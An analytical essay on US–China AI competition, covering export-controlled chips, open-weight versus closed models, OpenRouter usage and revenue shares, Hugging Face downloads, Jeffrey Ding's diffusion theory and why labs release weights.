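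- **The end of 2027.** If Chinese companies have about 6 million H100-equivalents, the November rule has worked and nothing has replaced the rented chips. If they have close to 9 million, they have found other sources.
- **Late 2027 or early 2028.** DeepSeek's site in Inner Mongolia could begin partial operation, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. A long delay would suggest that Huawei still can't make enough chips.

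## Whether the two countries are developing AI for different ends

Institutions may affect what companies build and how widely people use it more than they affect how capable the models are. In the strongest form of this claim, American labs sell access to the most capable closed models, while China spreads cheap open-weight models through its factories, offices and public services. If so, a six-month lag matters less than it seems, because the two countries have different goals.

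JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the two strategies as "fundamentally different bets". The American bet is that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, so the money goes into advanced hardware and frontier research. China is betting that widespread use matters more, and that a much cheaper model with 90% of the ability will be chosen for most practical tasks. Chinese companies can also sell models alongside the cloud and telecoms networks they have built in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which could give China influence over technical standards there. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) quotes an interview in which Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly argues that China is "running a different kind of race".

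The idea that the two countries are developing AI for different ends describes their governments better than their labs. Moonshot and DeepSeek put much of their effort into coding and agent work, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and they compete for some of the same customers. American companies also seek widespread use. ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits in December 2025 and DeepSeek had 451 million, according to web-traffic data cited by Luong.

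Even China's emphasis on robots may reflect a different route more than a different goal. Luong notes that many Chinese researchers think AI that acts in the physical world will lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. American labs are pursuing artificial general intelligence too, mostly with language models.

### The two loops

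Luong's paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes two feedback loops, one in software and one in industry, through which the Chinese approach could succeed even if Chinese models never catch up.

The software loop starts when a lab publishes a model's weights. Developers adapt the model and publish their versions, other developers build on those, and the growing collection attracts more users. For example, ByteDance turned one of Alibaba's Qwen models into a small model that writes video captions. In late 2025, that captioning model was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. By the end of that year, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

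The industrial loop starts when a factory adapts one of these models, perhaps to spot faulty products. The factory's cameras and sensors then produce data that nobody could collect from the web. The data improve the model, so the factory uses it for harder jobs, which produce more data. In one factory in Guangdong, AI inspection using data from high-definition cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year.

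Small models connect the two loops. Nvidia researchers cited by Luong argue that small models can handle most of the routine steps in an agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. A factory can adapt and run one without the most advanced chips, so American export controls do little to stop it. This is the paper's best policy point, because the controls could slow frontier training and still leave Chinese industry free to use AI.

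The software loop gives a country less of an advantage than it first appears. Anyone, including American companies, can download Qwen and its derivatives, so the improvements don't stay in China. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines also sends nothing back to the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, handle their customers' requests on servers they control or rent, so they can learn something about where their models fail.

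In the industrial loop, the data stay in China but may not reach the AI labs. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in April 2025 that the country's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". Even if factories shared everything, pictures of faulty parts would improve inspection models but would not make a frontier model better at law or mathematics. The loop could therefore give China better industrial AI, but it is unlikely to close the gap at the frontier.

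There is also little evidence yet that the industrial loop compounds, with each round of data making the next model better. The Guangdong factory shows only that AI can save money. The number of industrial robots wouldn't settle the question either, because most of them repeat programmed movements and don't learn from the data they generate.

### Which models people use

Chinese models lead on some measures of use and trail far behind on others. The first row of the table comes from Akimitsu, and the next two come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading open models. The last two rows come from RAND and Microsoft, as cited by Luong.

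| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 66% (open-weight models) | 33% |
| Downloads of leading open models, up to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Share of new models adapted from open ones, February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| Share of visits to leading chatbots' websites, August 2025 | At most 7% | 93% |
| People who use AI from any country, second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 28.3% |

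The first four rows group models by where their developers are based. Only the last row, which groups people by where they live, shows how widely people in each country use AI.

OpenRouter's figures show how quickly developers have taken up Chinese models. In late November 2025 only one of the nine most-used models on the platform was Chinese. A year later six were, and they processed 111 trillion tokens in a week, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models, as reported in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). (Those nine models handled about 62% of the week's traffic, so the comparison leaves out a good deal.)

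July's 66% was probably not a fluke. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts open-weight models at 78% of total use in the last full week of November. Seven Chinese developers account for 83% of open-weight use, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). If that share also held in late November, Chinese open-weight models had about 65% of total use.

OpenRouter covers only the requests that developers send through its platform. Yicai Global points out that it excludes model developers' own paid services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. It therefore misses most ChatGPT users. It also misses most of the factories and offices where China's strategy is supposed to be working, so it is poor evidence for or against that strategy.

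Download counts are also an unreliable measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests, but may count only one download from a company that serves the model to a million customers. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, or 82% of the Chinese total. China's lead in downloads therefore comes largely from Alibaba's small models. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of the past year's downloads across its whole site at 41%, still the largest of any country.

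Lambert and Brand also divide each model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same number of days after release. On this measure, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 20.3 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. Developers don't seem to prefer open models just because they are Chinese, and they adopt good American ones quickly.

### Use and revenue

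Counting tokens exaggerates the popularity of models that do a lot of agent work. An agent typically resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step of a task. OpenRouter found that the average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. By November agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. Anyone paying for these repeated tokens has a strong reason to choose a cheap model.

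Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter, despite handling only 22% of the tokens. If their share of spending was 74%, the average price of a closed model's token, relative to an open one's, was

(74 / 22) / (26 / 78) = about 10

The web-hosting company Vercel saw a similar pattern among its customers in June. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that open-weight models handled 29% of tokens for less than 4% of spending, while Anthropic's models handled 32% of tokens for 61% of spending. Customers therefore paid at least roughly 14 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for open-weight ones. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that open models capture only 4% of AI revenue. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to understate that figure.

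Businesses also find open models harder to deploy. In Mozilla's survey of more than 1,400 developers, 89% of firms used at least one open-source AI component. But Business Standard (2026) reports that only 51% of organisations adopting open models got them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The survey covers open models from every country, so it is weak evidence about Chinese ones in particular, and it doesn't compare adoption by American and Chinese companies.

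Chinese labs do win some expensive work. Writing software to a given plan attracts more spending on OpenRouter than any other kind of task. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. Moonshot is therefore competing for the customers that American labs most want.

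The Chinese strategy can succeed despite low revenue if its aim is to spread AI through the economy, since cheap models serve that aim and users keep the savings. But the labs are worse off, because they need revenue to pay for the next model. The strategy's two goals, cheap AI for everyone and labs that stay near the frontier, therefore conflict unless investors or the state cover the shortfall.

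### Ding's diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the main theoretical argument for caring more about use than invention. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in nearly every part of an economy. In China Leadership Monitor, Ding argues that the countries that gained technological leadership in past industrial revolutions were better than their rivals at adopting such technologies on a large scale. UBS gives the example of Britain, which had an early lead in steam power but later lost its dominance to the United States and Germany.

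Simple arithmetic shows why adoption can outweigh quality. Suppose that a good AI model raises a company's output by 10% and a slightly better one raises it by 11%. If 30% of companies in one country use the good model, total output rises by about 3%. If 15% of companies in another country use the better one, output there rises by only 1.65%. (These numbers are invented, and they assume companies of equal size.)

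Ding doesn't think China is good at diffusion, though people often use this theory to explain why China might win with weaker models. Ding (2024) argues in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* that assessments of China's rise put too much weight on its ability to produce new inventions and too little on its ability to spread them. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, draws the same distinction. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding argues that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies.

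Microsoft's surveys fit that view so far. In November 2025, CSIS cited an estimate that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. The later figures in the table are 16.3% and 28.3%, so the American lead grew from 10.9 to 12 percentage points. The change is too small and the interval too short to establish a trend, and Microsoft's data for China are less complete.

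However, China has more users in total. CSIS calculates that the earlier percentages amount to 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. The percentages matter more for Ding's theory, which is mainly about how thoroughly an economy adopts a technology, while the total matters more for Luong's loops, since more users can produce more data. Ding also made the case before DeepSeek's R1 and before the AI Plus action plan, which targets the weakness Ding describes. China may have improved since then, but surveys of individuals can't show whether its factories have.

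Ding's theory also implies a different view of Chinese models' popularity abroad from JPMorganChase's. For Ding, what matters is which economy uses a technology, wherever it comes from. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to Luong, so an American company gets the productivity gain. JPMorganChase sees foreign use as a Chinese advantage because it could bring influence over standards and data rules. Such influence is plausible where a Chinese company also runs the servers, but much weaker when an American firm downloads the weights and modifies them freely.

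### Why labs publish their weights

The United States has published more open AI models than China, although the Chinese government's encouragement makes open release look like a product of Chinese institutions. Luong reports that by the end of 2025 Epoch AI's database contained 622 American open models and 337 Chinese ones. The Chinese total had grown much faster, from 32 in 2022. China's 2017 AI plan promoted open-source platforms, and governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have since invested in open-source AI.

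A company's market position better explains many of these decisions. A lab that trails the leaders can't charge much for access, so it gives up little by publishing its weights, and it gains attention, recruits and customers. A leading lab that published its weights would be giving away its main product. A company that earns its money from something else, such as chips or cloud services, may also benefit when good models are free.

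This explains several American cases. Meta published its Llama models while it was behind OpenAI. But reports in late 2025 suggested that it would keep its next flagship model closed, partly because Chinese labs had learned from Llama. Nvidia, which sells the chips that models run on, released the open-weight Nemotron 3 in March 2026. By November, Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the nine most-used models on OpenRouter.

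Amazon, whose cloud business rents out computing power, also released an open-weight model, Ergo, in 2026. One of the largest American companies has thus used open release, which is thought of as the Chinese strategy.

Alibaba and ByteDance have instead kept their best models closed, and both have large businesses through which they can sell access. JPMorganChase expects more Chinese firms to restrict their most advanced systems, because frontier models are expensive to build and open release brings developers less money. It also raises the possibility that closed models will be adopted more durably if customers trust their security.

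The market explanation fits Kimi K3 less well. Moonshot published the model's weights even though it was closer to the frontier than earlier Chinese models. Two other pressures may explain that decision. Moonshot didn't have enough chips to serve everyone, largely because of American export controls, and open weights let other companies run the model on their own chips. Many foreign customers also distrust services based in China, largely because they fear the Chinese state, but they can run a downloaded model without sending Moonshot their data. Institutions in both countries thus give Chinese labs reasons to publish weights, even without an order from Beijing.

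### Whether low prices are a national strategy

Low prices also have a mixture of causes. Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, according to Luong, and the government subsidises some of their spending. But institutions are probably not the main cause, because the best Chinese models became more expensive as they improved.

In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, but K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, a quarter of GPT-5.2's $4.81. In July, Kimi K3 was only somewhat cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, the best open model was three points behind the best closed model and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla's figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. These comparisons measure price in slightly different ways, but they all suggest that Chinese developers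 charge more when customers will pay it.

The cheapest Chinese models still cost very little, and they have helped to lower the average price customers pay. On OpenRouter, that average fell from $0.88 to $0.14 per million paid tokens between early January and late November 2026. 凤凰网 reports that 28% of the fall came from customers switching to cheaper open-weight models and 33% from reusing text that models had already processed.

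That second saving depends more on engineering than on state support. OpenRouter found that a token of new input costs nearly eight times as much as one the model has already processed and stored. A lab that can store processed input cheaply can therefore undercut its rivals on agent work, which now dominates traffic. DeepSeek's compressed caches presumably help it do this.
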